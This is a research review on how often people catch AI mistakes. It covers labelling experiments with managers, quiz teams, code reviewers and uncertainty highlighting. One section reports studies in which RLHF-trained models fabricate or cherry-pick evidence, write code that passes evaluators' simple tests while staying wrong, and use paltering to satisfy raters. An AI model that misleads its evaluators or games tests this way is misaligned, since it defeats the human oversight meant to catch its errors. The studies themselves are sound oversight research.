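A bigger limit on what companies can conclude is that Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels but could not randomise which firms had AI agents on their organisation charts. Firms that did tend to be larger, and their managers in the study held more junior positions. Somewhat oddly, these managers were more likely than others to say that their organisation frames AI as a tool (76% against 56%) and as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also that it dissuades people from using AI (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages, or these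 managers may tick more boxes. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that adding an AI agent to a firm's chart would make its managers more careless.

### More than a label changed

The prompts also differed in ways that a company could separate from the software's role. In the tool version, the software was new and the manager had started the draft, whereas ALEX-3 had been around for six months and had written the draft as a member of the team. A sensible manager might check a new tool closely and relax after six months without trouble, whatever the company calls the software.

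In the human-employee group, Alex had also been on the team for six months and appeared on the chart, yet managers checked his work no less well. Time on the job therefore can't be the full explanation, unless people think six months tells them more about software than about a new colleague.

The effect of who started the draft is harder to rule out. Wiles and colleagues would probably regard who starts the draft as part of what makes something a tool, because people feel responsible for what they produce with one. But a company could give its assistant a name and a place on the organization chart and still have managers start every draft themselves. The experiment doesn't show which of these choices affects how carefully people check the work.

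None of the three labels was "copilot". The tool prompt is closest to how people use most copilots, because the manager starts the draft, but "copilot" also suggests a colleague. The results could support a guess that the word makes people check more carefully, or that it makes them check less carefully.

### How the press told it

Many of these qualifications disappeared as the finding spread. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by three of the researchers and a colleague. It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. About 1,200 managers took the survey, but the drop in error detection comes from a subgroup of perhaps 190. Neither summary mentions this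 subgroup or the lack of an average effect.

The newsletter Confluence (2026) also presents the result as general. Infobae describes the experiment as involving dozens of companies with AI employees, although only 23% of the managers surveyed said their firm listed AI agents on a chart. HCAMag opens by claiming that managers review an AI's work less carefully as soon as they start to think of it as a coworker, but says further down that the label barely mattered for most of them. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, likewise opens with the harms, including lower review quality, and says only later that the differences between the groups were generally insignificant. He also describes the subgroup's 16% drop as a fall in "monitoring intensity", although F1 measures what managers flagged, not how hard they looked.

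The reported percentages vary less than the claims based on them. The 16% figure is the drop in F1 in the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary. F1 also counts false alarms, so it isn't quite the share of errors caught. That share, called recall, fell in the same draft from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. Heil gives 17% from the newer version. These figures all describe roughly the same drop, and leaving out the subgroup is a far more serious mistake than choosing the wrong figure.

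Some accounts also mix survey results with experimental ones. BCG says managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leadership framed AI as people, and Krass lists damage to identity and trust among the effects of treating agents as employees. The evidence for this in the March draft is correlational and comes from the survey. When Wiles and colleagues randomised the label, they found no effect on worries about job security or on interest in adopting AI.

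### Whose mistake is it?

Wiles and colleagues think accountability explains the subgroup result, because people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the outcome. A manager who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but Wiles told HCAMag that a manager who calls the spreadsheet Steve may eventually blame Steve. One manager the researchers interviewed works at a firm with an AI agent called Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

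When people shift some of the blame for an error to a human employee, the organisation can still train or discipline that employee, or withhold a bonus. It can't penalise an AI agent in these ways. Another manager told the researchers that an error by the AI is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, in which people feel that the system is responsible but the organisation can only hold humans to account.

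The results fit this explanation reasonably well. At firms with AI agents on the org chart, the AI-employee label moved about 9 points of responsibility away from the manager and about 8 points towards the AI system. Managers did not become detectably more confident in signing off the documents, or more willing to give AI authority over decisions. If they had checked less because they trusted ALEX-3 more, their confidence or their willingness would probably have risen.

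The results for the human-employee label are also consistent with this. The label raised the share of responsibility assigned to the manager's team, which presumably included Alex, by about 12 points, but most of those points came from the share assigned to the AI system, which had no part in that scenario. The manager's own share fell by only about 3 points, within the margin of error, and checking did not get worse.

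The timing weakens this explanation, because managers divided up the responsibility after they had reviewed the documents. Those who had checked carelessly may then have looked to shift the blame. Infobae reports Wiles's view that managers could blame the technical team or the executives who had pushed for AI employees. But at firms with AI agents on the chart, the label did not increase the share of responsibility assigned to leadership, and the technical team was not one of the listed options.

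HCAMag also gives a different explanation, that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. This is trust in the employer more than in the software. The sign-off question should have measured some of that trust, but a manager can doubt a particular document and still assume that the company vetted the AI that wrote it.

Petersen and Almore's experiment on blame provides some independent support for the idea that wording shifts responsibility, but not for the idea that this shift makes people check less carefully.

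Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and ensuring that a second review adds to careful checking instead of replacing it. This advice is sensible, and naming an owner takes little effort, but the experiment did not test any of it. It could have tested whether clear ownership is enough to restore the missing 7 points by telling a fourth group of managers that ALEX-3 had written the drafts and that they would personally answer for any errors.

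## How many mistakes do people catch when nothing marks them?

When nothing marks an AI's mistakes, people catch from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths of them, depending on who is checking and what they are checking. The managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught 41%, which is near the middle of that range. Much of the variation seems to come from whether people have their own answer before they see the AI's. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so knowing this is evidently not enough to make them catch mistakes reliably.

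### What people say they do

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. Some of the team work at Google and the others at the Ad Council Research Institute. They ran the survey in May 2025, so the answers reflect habits formed on older models.

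Of those surveyed, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 2% said it never does, and 11% found its results very trustworthy. AI users and non-users gave broadly similar answers about how often it makes mistakes.

The researchers also asked an open question about whether people check the results, and received 890 usable answers. About 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

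It isn't clear how much checking this involves. Only 25% described comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine, the links the AI provided or a human expert. The real share is probably higher, because many people answered "yes" without saying how they checked. But some may only reread the answer, and a few mentioned looking at grammar and tone. Neither would reveal the wrong growth rate in the manager's report.

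About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means they only check errors that look wrong. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check at all when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Others skip checking because the task is unimportant or because they trust the AI. One person explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

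Surveys also can't show how many errors people miss, because people can only report the ones they noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered a hallucination, a plausible but false statement from a language model. Another 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

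Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. This may reflect which hallucinations people notice more than what hallucinations are usually like, because someone who recognises them by their poor quality will not have noticed the well-written ones.

### Doubt, checking and reliance

Experiments often fail to distinguish between saying that AI makes mistakes, checking an answer and refusing to act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on assistants that people reasonably take to speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. It separates three steps. Scepticism means recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal the error.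 Reliance means letting the response affect a decision.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives three customers the wrong refund policy. The first may doubt it but book anyway, because finding the real policy would take too long. The second may look up the policy, misread the page and come away reassured. The third may ignore the chatbot because they dislike chatbots in general, and so avoid the error without noticing it. An experiment that records only whether people followed the advice would count the third customer as having caught the mistake.

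All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When people in these studies follow wrong advice less often, it is often unclear whether they noticed the errors or just followed less advice overall. Only one study in the table, by Pak and colleagues, uses signal-detection sensitivity and response bias as its outcomes, which would distinguish these explanations. It tested a quiz chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones.

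The review gives no detection rate of its own, and it found few direct studies of real organisations' assistants. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as answering trivia questions or choosing a car with the help of AI search. Participants in many laboratory tasks are asked to judge answers, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes and probably leads them to catch more than a customer who wants to finish a booking would. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary cooperative conversation rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

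Readers might be prompted to check a response because it looks odd, or because it contains a kind of content they know may be wrong, such as numbers, citations or medical guidance. The second prompt would help even when a mistake looks ordinary. For example, a manager who always checks growth rates would catch an incorrect figure of 14.2%. But none of the studies compared categories of content, so they don't show whether people check numbers or citations more carefully than other claims.

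### Quiz teams that kept their own answers

The most encouraging numbers come from two quiz tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), where nine teams of experienced quiz players worked with AI teammates. On the bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and settled on a final answer for points. The researchers recorded the first answer, so they could see what the AI's advice changed.

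The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases. When a team was wrong at first and an AI had the right answer, the team missed it in 3.9% of cases.

Both figures average over many easy cases. Gor and colleagues count 666 cases in which the team was right at first. In 604 of them, at least one AI gave the same answer, so the team had little reason to change its mind. In the other 62, neither AI agreed with the team, and the team gave up its right answer eight times (12.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

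The 3.9% hides a much bigger contrast. In the 31 cases where one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When an AI happens to make the same mistake as a person, its answer can look like independent confirmation. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because the 666 cases behind the first figure and the 998 behind the second add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the researchers recorded.

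The cases most relevant to a manager reading a draft are those in which the team had no firm answer, since most people who ask an AI for a draft are in the same position. In about half of the decisions, the team had no first answer or wasn't confident in it, and it then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so teams accepted roughly 190 wrong answers. The 1.7% figure leaves out most of these errors, because the team usually had no right answer to abandon and so few of them can count as overreliance by the study's definition. The players weren't being careless, since a team that doesn't know the answer can hardly do better than take a plausible one.

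These players differed from people reviewing AI output at work in several ways. They had about three years of competitive experience on average, and some had more than seven. They committed to an answer before seeing the AI's and could argue about it with teammates. They played for points and small prizes, and they soon found out how reliable their AI teammates were. They also saw two AI answers side by side. When the answers differed, at least one had to be wrong, which gave players a rough warning of error that a single assistant's draft doesn't provide.

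Gor and colleagues didn't vary these features separately, so we can't tell from the tournaments which of them mattered. Expertise alone probably isn't the explanation, since wrong AI suggestions often misled very experienced radiologists. Having an answer of one's own seems a more promising explanation. Teams with a right answer that neither AI shared gave it up in 5 of 56 cases when they were confident and in 3 of 6 when they were unsure. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the difference fits Bainbridge's argument about what people lose when they only monitor.

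### Errors that look like good work

Even these experts relied on superficial features when they chose between two AI answers. Gor and colleagues measured how well single features of an explanation predicted which answer a team would choose and which answer was right. Quotation marks predicted the team's choice with 70% accuracy, and similarity to the question's wording predicted it with 66% accuracy, but both were weak signs that an answer was right. GPT-4o's rating of whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, but it was of little use for predicting the team's choice. Citing specific clues from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both the team's choice and correctness.

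Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at such cues more closely in *Plausibility as Failure*, though with a tiny group. Three academics on the research team judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. Two other members of the team judged the same answers separately, then looked for problems the three had missed.

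The three evaluators tended to reward length, formal structure and the number of references. They paid more attention to references in the second round but had no consistent way of checking whether the sources were real or relevant. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". Length did not indicate quality. When asked about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Oliveira and colleagues did not find that Gemini's information was proportionally better.

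Some of the errors that evaluators missed were visible on the page. In one prompt, a traveller asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals on other dates and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this. They seem to have seen extra detail as added value even when the traveller couldn't use it.

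In the last round, the prompts asked about things that don't exist. Le Chat described the changes introduced by a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini confirmed that a fictitious summit had taken place in Brussels and listed its outcomes, citing credible references on related topics. Those references would reassure anyone who only glanced at them, and a reader would have to open them to find that none mentioned the summit.

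Oliveira and colleagues also stress that no evaluator objected to Gemini's answer about the charter. That example is more debatable, because Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist before speculating about related changes at UNESCO, and an evaluator could reasonably have given it credit for avoiding the trap.

The study reports no detection rate and has no comparison group, and the two analysts decided what counted as a missed problem. Its examples are still useful because the evaluators were academics who knew the study was about how people judge AI answers, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most readers do.

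People reasonably treat length and references as signs of care in human writing. Someone who writes a long answer with a dozen references has usually put in some work and has probably opened at least a few of the sources. A language model can produce both without looking anything up, so they are much weaker evidence of care in its answers.

### What happens when training rewards approval

Some training methods could make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook a kind of error, training is unlikely to remove it and may even encourage it.

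In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which answer was right. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide, earning $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

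The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, readers caught 53% to 59% of the wrong answers and students caught about 70% of the wrong programs. These figures are generous, because Wen and colleagues counted an evaluator who was exactly 50% sure as rejecting the output. Someone guessing at random would catch half of the wrong answers.

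RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the evaluators' approval. With the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, up from 42.9%. That is worse than random guessing, even though they had the passage and were paid extra to be right.

The programming task shows most clearly how this can happen. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this testing, the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. After training, the model produced partly incorrect programs that still passed all the students' tests. Its programs were also less readable and had fewer of the common errors that people usually look for. In the reading task, the trained models made up evidence or picked evidence to support wrong answers.

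Later work casts doubt on whether this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages severely. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. Together, these problems gave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly.

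Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading setups with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. In the original training, the reward had gone up as accuracy went down, which was a warning sign. Chandna and colleagues did not see this pattern, even when they brought back the shortened passages, which suggests that it had also depended on the older model or its prompts.

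Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the training had also cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Their criticism concerns how the models came to write such convincing wrong answers, and it leaves the human results largely intact. People with the passage in front of them still caught far fewer errors when the arguments became more persuasive. However, the experiment is no longer strong evidence that standard RLHF produces that change. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

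A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. This supports the worry that a model can become less honest while satisfying users more. But the study measured the model's language, not how many errors people catch, so it doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' main result.

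### Medicine, code and law

In medicine, the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues still offers one of the clearest measurements. Radiologists made mistakes far more often when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They also made some without a misleading suggestion, so not every incorrect rating shows deference to the AI.

Patients who consult an AI directly may not know enough to describe their symptoms well or to judge the answer. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work through ten clinical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources. The study measured the quality of final decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people noticed.

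Wen and colleagues' experiment with students gives a rough detection rate of 70% for code before RLHF. The students' task was in some ways easier than most code review, because each program addressed one self-contained problem, and the students had the full description and could run the code. A reviewer at a software company has to consider how a change affects the rest of a system, which someone else may have written years ago. But the reviewer may know the system well, and the company probably has better automated tests than two or three written in ten minutes.

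The volume of code is another difference. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a longitudinal study of a company with a "2x" mandate. If a team writes twice as much code and reviewers work the same hours, each change gets half as much attention unless the company reviews a smaller share of the code. A company can measure the strain on reviewers from its own records, such as how long changes wait for review. The detection rate is harder to measure because undiscovered bugs don't appear in the records.

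The experiments that do give a detection rate produce very different numbers:

| Reviewers | What they judged | Wrong outputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz teams, in Gor and colleagues | AI answers that contradicted their own right answer | 87% |
| Programming students, in Wen and colleagues | Short programs, before RLHF | 70% |
| Hired readers, in Wen and colleagues | Answers about a passage, before RLHF | 53% to 59% |
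| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion | 46% |
| Managers who thought a tool wrote the drafts | Job descriptions and budgets | 41% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion | 20% |

The tasks differed too much for these results to show whether students or managers are better reviewers. The students judged one program at a time, so guessing would have caught about half of the errors. The managers had to find errors in ordinary documents without knowing how many there were, and random highlighting would have caught very few. The managers' 41% may reflect more skill than the hired readers' 53% to 59%. For the radiologists, "caught" means that they gave the correct rating, which is harder than rejecting the wrong one. The top row is the only one in which every reviewer already had the right answer.

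Tests of a new design should therefore compare how many errors people catch on the same task with and without it, rather than rely on a general figure for how well people catch AI errors. Finding 60% of errors with a new interface would be a big improvement on the managers' task but a poor result on the students'.

Law has many recorded failures to catch AI mistakes, but no comparable measure of how often people catch them. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that contained fabricated citations or other false authorities from AI. The courts treated these as failures by the lawyers to verify their work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was available elsewhere on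 its website.

A fabricated case citation is hard to spot but easy to check. An invented case name looks like any other, so rereading the filing won't expose it, but searching a legal database should. The lawyers who filed these citations probably could have searched but saw little reason to. Opposing lawyers have an obvious reason to check, which may be why so many of these errors come to light.

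The list of such cases can't show what share of fabricated citations lawyers catch, however long it grows. If 100 reach the courts, lawyers may have removed another 100 before filing, a detection rate of 50%, or another 9,900, a rate of 99%. The list omits false citations that lawyers deleted from drafts, which nobody records publicly, and those that reached a court and went unnoticed. The number of cases can also rise because more lawyers use AI or opponents check more carefully, even if lawyers are no more careless than before.

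Scientific papers have the same problem, but researchers can estimate how many errors get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks how many citations in four large collections of papers don't match any known publication. Some of these citations predate language models, because people misspell titles and databases have gaps. The study treats that earlier rate as a baseline and attributes the later excess to hallucination. This avoids having to decide whether an AI produced each suspicious reference, which is difficult when a real source may be an obscure report or a foreign newspaper article.

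The excess counts false citations that survived every check before publication, so it still isn't a detection rate. To obtain one, researchers would also need to know how many false citations were in the drafts:

share caught = 1 − E / (a × f)

Here E is the excess of false citations in published papers, a is the share of all citations that an AI supplied, and f is the share of those that were false. Suppose AI supplied 20% of citations and 5% of them were false. Then false citations from AI would have made up 1% of all citations in the drafts, and an excess of 0.2% in print would mean that authors, reviewers and editors had caught 80% of them. If AI supplied only 10% of citations, the same excess would mean that they had caught 60%. Tests of language models give a rough idea of f, and an audit like this one can estimate E. The share a is much harder to estimate, because authors seldom say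 which references an AI gave them.

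## Does marking doubtful passages help people find errors?

Marking doubtful passages helps if the marks cover enough of the real errors, and the main experiments differ greatly in how many they cover. In one experiment, red marks on a wrong number doubled the share of shoppers who chose the right car. In another, marks on improbable words did not help programmers. In a test with medical questions, such marks made people slightly more likely to accept the AI's answer.

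### How software decides what to mark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. The form of uncertainty highlighting that takes the least computation colours the tokens that had a low probability, because the model has already calculated these numbers.

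A low probability can just mean that there were many good ways to continue. Suppose the assistant writing the quarterly report could say that revenue "grew", "rose", "increased" or "climbed", and gives each verb a probability of 25%. Whichever it picks will look 75% uncertain, although no fact is in doubt. If it then copies 14.2% from the wrong cell of the spreadsheet, it may give that figure a probability of 97%. The interface would then colour the verb but not the wrong figure.

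When a tool highlights the low-probability parts of generated code, a programmer may wrongly take a highlight as a sign of a bug. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model has many options when it names a new variable, so any name it picks will have a low probability.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, either in the whole answer or in each step of its reasoning. This score is at least meant to reflect the claim rather than its wording. But Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that models often remain overconfident when they are wrong, so many errors would carry a high score.

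A developer can also train a separate system to predict which parts people will need to change. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this an edit model and suggest that companies could build one from records of how programmers edit AI-written code. This comes closer to what a reviewer needs, but if people never notice a certain kind of mistake, they never edit it, and the edit model doesn't learn to mark it. The marks would therefore be most reliable for errors that people already catch.

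Newer methods mark whole claims. *SpanUQ* (2026) rates phrases such as "Polish physicist" or "1901" for uncertainty, because scores for single tokens are noisy and hard to interpret. It scores between 0.91 and 0.94 at picking out the uncertain phrases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, its training labels come from comparing several generated answers, so this result seems to show how well it predicts where the model's answers would vary. It would still rate a mistake as certain if the model made it every time.

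### Programmers with two kinds of highlight

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared token probabilities with an edit model as ways to choose which code to highlight, in an experiment with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, and started each one from a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex. One solution had no highlights, one highlighted improbable tokens, and one highlighted tokens that the edit model predicted people were likely to edit.

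To find those tokens, the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to fix the same solutions, with six working on each. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. This is close to having an answer key, which a real product wouldn't have. The researchers also set the cut-off for improbable tokens so that both methods coloured about 200 characters across the three tasks and neither had an advantage from colouring more of the code.

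| Average per task | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens. They also passed more tests, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good highlights save time than that they help people fix more errors. With only 30 programmers, it could easily have missed a real improvement in tests passed.

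The clearest sign that highlights changed behaviour is that programmers left 35.3% of the tokens picked out by the edit model unchanged when they were highlighted, compared with 53.5% when they weren't. Highlighting improbable tokens barely changed the figure, from 76.8% to 73.9%, so people evidently don't change code just because it is coloured. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, the improbable tokens included "class", "if" and "return", all of which were correct, while the edit model highlighted only a stray zero that the programmer needed to delete.

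Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that programmers with highlights kept 87.1% of the tokens that the edit model left unmarked, while programmers without highlights kept 79.3% of all tokens. The 79.3% includes the troublesome tokens that the edit model would have marked, so the gap doesn't show that people neglect unmarked code. The published averages imply that the model marked about 23% of tokens. Programmers without highlights kept roughly 87% of the other tokens, almost exactly the same share as programmers with highlights.

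More worryingly, several programmers said in interviews that they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass the tests but left one special case broken. Three of the nine programmers with the edit model's highlights submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with the edit model's highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, but the groups are too small to show that the highlights made them stop looking.

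Highlighting can't mark omissions like that missing case, because there is no code to colour. Even when the highlights were in the right place, some programmers didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line. A critique written by a second model could give the reason for a problem as well as its location.

### A red number in a car search

Token probabilities are more likely to be useful for marking doubtful numbers than doubtful wording. A model can describe growth with many different verbs, but a car has only one correct length, so a low probability for the figure is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, marked numbers in a shopping task. Participants chose between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business, and the better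 one had more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment, which did not mark doubtful passages, compared an ordinary search engine with an AI search tool among 90 people. For the last pair of vehicles, the AI tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for seats down. Of the people using the search engine, 93% chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI. The wrong figure was unusually small for such a large vehicle, but nobody who received it asked the AI again.

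In the second experiment, 120 people used the same kind of AI tool, running on GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities. One group saw plain text. Another saw a number in red if its probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. All three groups did well on the first two pairs. On the third, where the AI's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with red and green.

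Guessing between the two vehicles would be right half the time. The AI's mistake made the plain-text group do much worse than chance, and the marks raised the other groups to about chance or slightly better. That is a big improvement, but many people still chose the wrong vehicle despite seeing a number marked in red.

The marks worked mostly by getting people to ask a second question. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who had put the whole comparison into their first query. Without marks, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up when the AI was right, and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 followed up when the AI was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. If we count a follow-up as flagging an error, d′ rises from 0 to about 0.8. The numbers are small, but participants don't seem to have just become more suspicious of every answer, because most of the extra follow-ups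 came when the AI was wrong.

Most of this would not have shown up in trust ratings alone. The tool's average reliability rating was 4.1 out of 5 without marks, 3.8 with red marks and 4.0 with red and green marks. Neither difference from unmarked text was statistically significant.

The experiment favored the marks in two ways. The researchers chose an error on which the model was likely to have low confidence, so the red marks usually fell in the right place. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first query about the third pair, so anyone who asked again could get the right answer. In an ordinary product, asking again might produce the same mistake.

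### Executive summaries with some errors left unmarked

A manager checking a long draft has a harder task than a shopper checking one number marked in red, because some of the draft's errors may be unmarked. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment closer to the manager's task. Gosline, a research scientist at MIT Sloan, ran it with the consulting firm Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), a commentary by an Accenture executive, reports that the participants were 140 of the firm's research professionals.

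The participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little text from ChatGPT as they liked. One group received the text without highlighting. A second group saw statements that might be untrue highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things the prompt had asked for but ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple highlighting on text that was probably right because it matched the prompt and other sources. The researchers deliberately left some planted errors unmarked.

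Participants without highlighting found 17% of the omissions. The group with orange and blue found 54%, and the group with all three colours found 48%. The blue list showed participants what was missing, so it is a little surprising that they didn't find more. Some of them may have read the list and decided that the missing material didn't belong in a summary.

The results for errors are harder to interpret because MIT Sloan Management Review reports only relative differences, not the underlying rates. People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. If people without highlighting had missed 60 of 100 errors in each summary, for example, the others would have missed about 46 in the first and about 55 in the second. The gain in the second summary would be fairly small.

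The article also doesn't report separate detection rates for marked and unmarked errors, or how many of each kind the 31% and 10% include, so we can't tell whether people neglected the unmarked ones. If those figures cover mainly unmarked planted errors, highlighting made people read the rest of the text more carefully. But if most of the errors were marked, people could have caught more overall while paying less attention to everything else.

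The purple highlights do not seem to have been worth the extra time. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the group without highlighting on the first summary and 61% longer on the second, yet they found no more omissions than people who saw only orange and blue. Orange and blue highlights alone did not add a statistically significant amount of time.

Participants in all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline suggests this shows overconfidence. A simpler possibility is that the highlights showed people where the errors were without teaching them much about what AI errors look like, in which case their answers were accurate.

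### Medical answers marked by word, by step or as a whole

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters how finely an interface marks doubtful text. They recruited 275 people online in the US and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, which left 192, or 48 in each of four groups. The participants had used language models before, most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

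All participants answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions, which the researchers had chosen to be too hard for most laypeople to answer on their own or with a quick search. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had written in advance. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google from a panel on the same page.

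One group saw no marks. A second group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, connecting the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a stated uncertainty for each. The last group saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the token probability was lower, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

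The table shows the results, with the rejection rates calculated from the share of people who agreed with right and wrong answers.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answers | 48% | 45% | 48% | 43% |
| Rejected the AI's right answers | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
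| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People agreed with the AI more often when doubtful words were marked, although the marks were meant to make them more careful. They rejected fewer right answers, but also fewer wrong ones. A separate table in the paper, which splits the results by whether the AI was right, shows a larger fall in the rejection of wrong answers, from 53% without marks to 42% with them.

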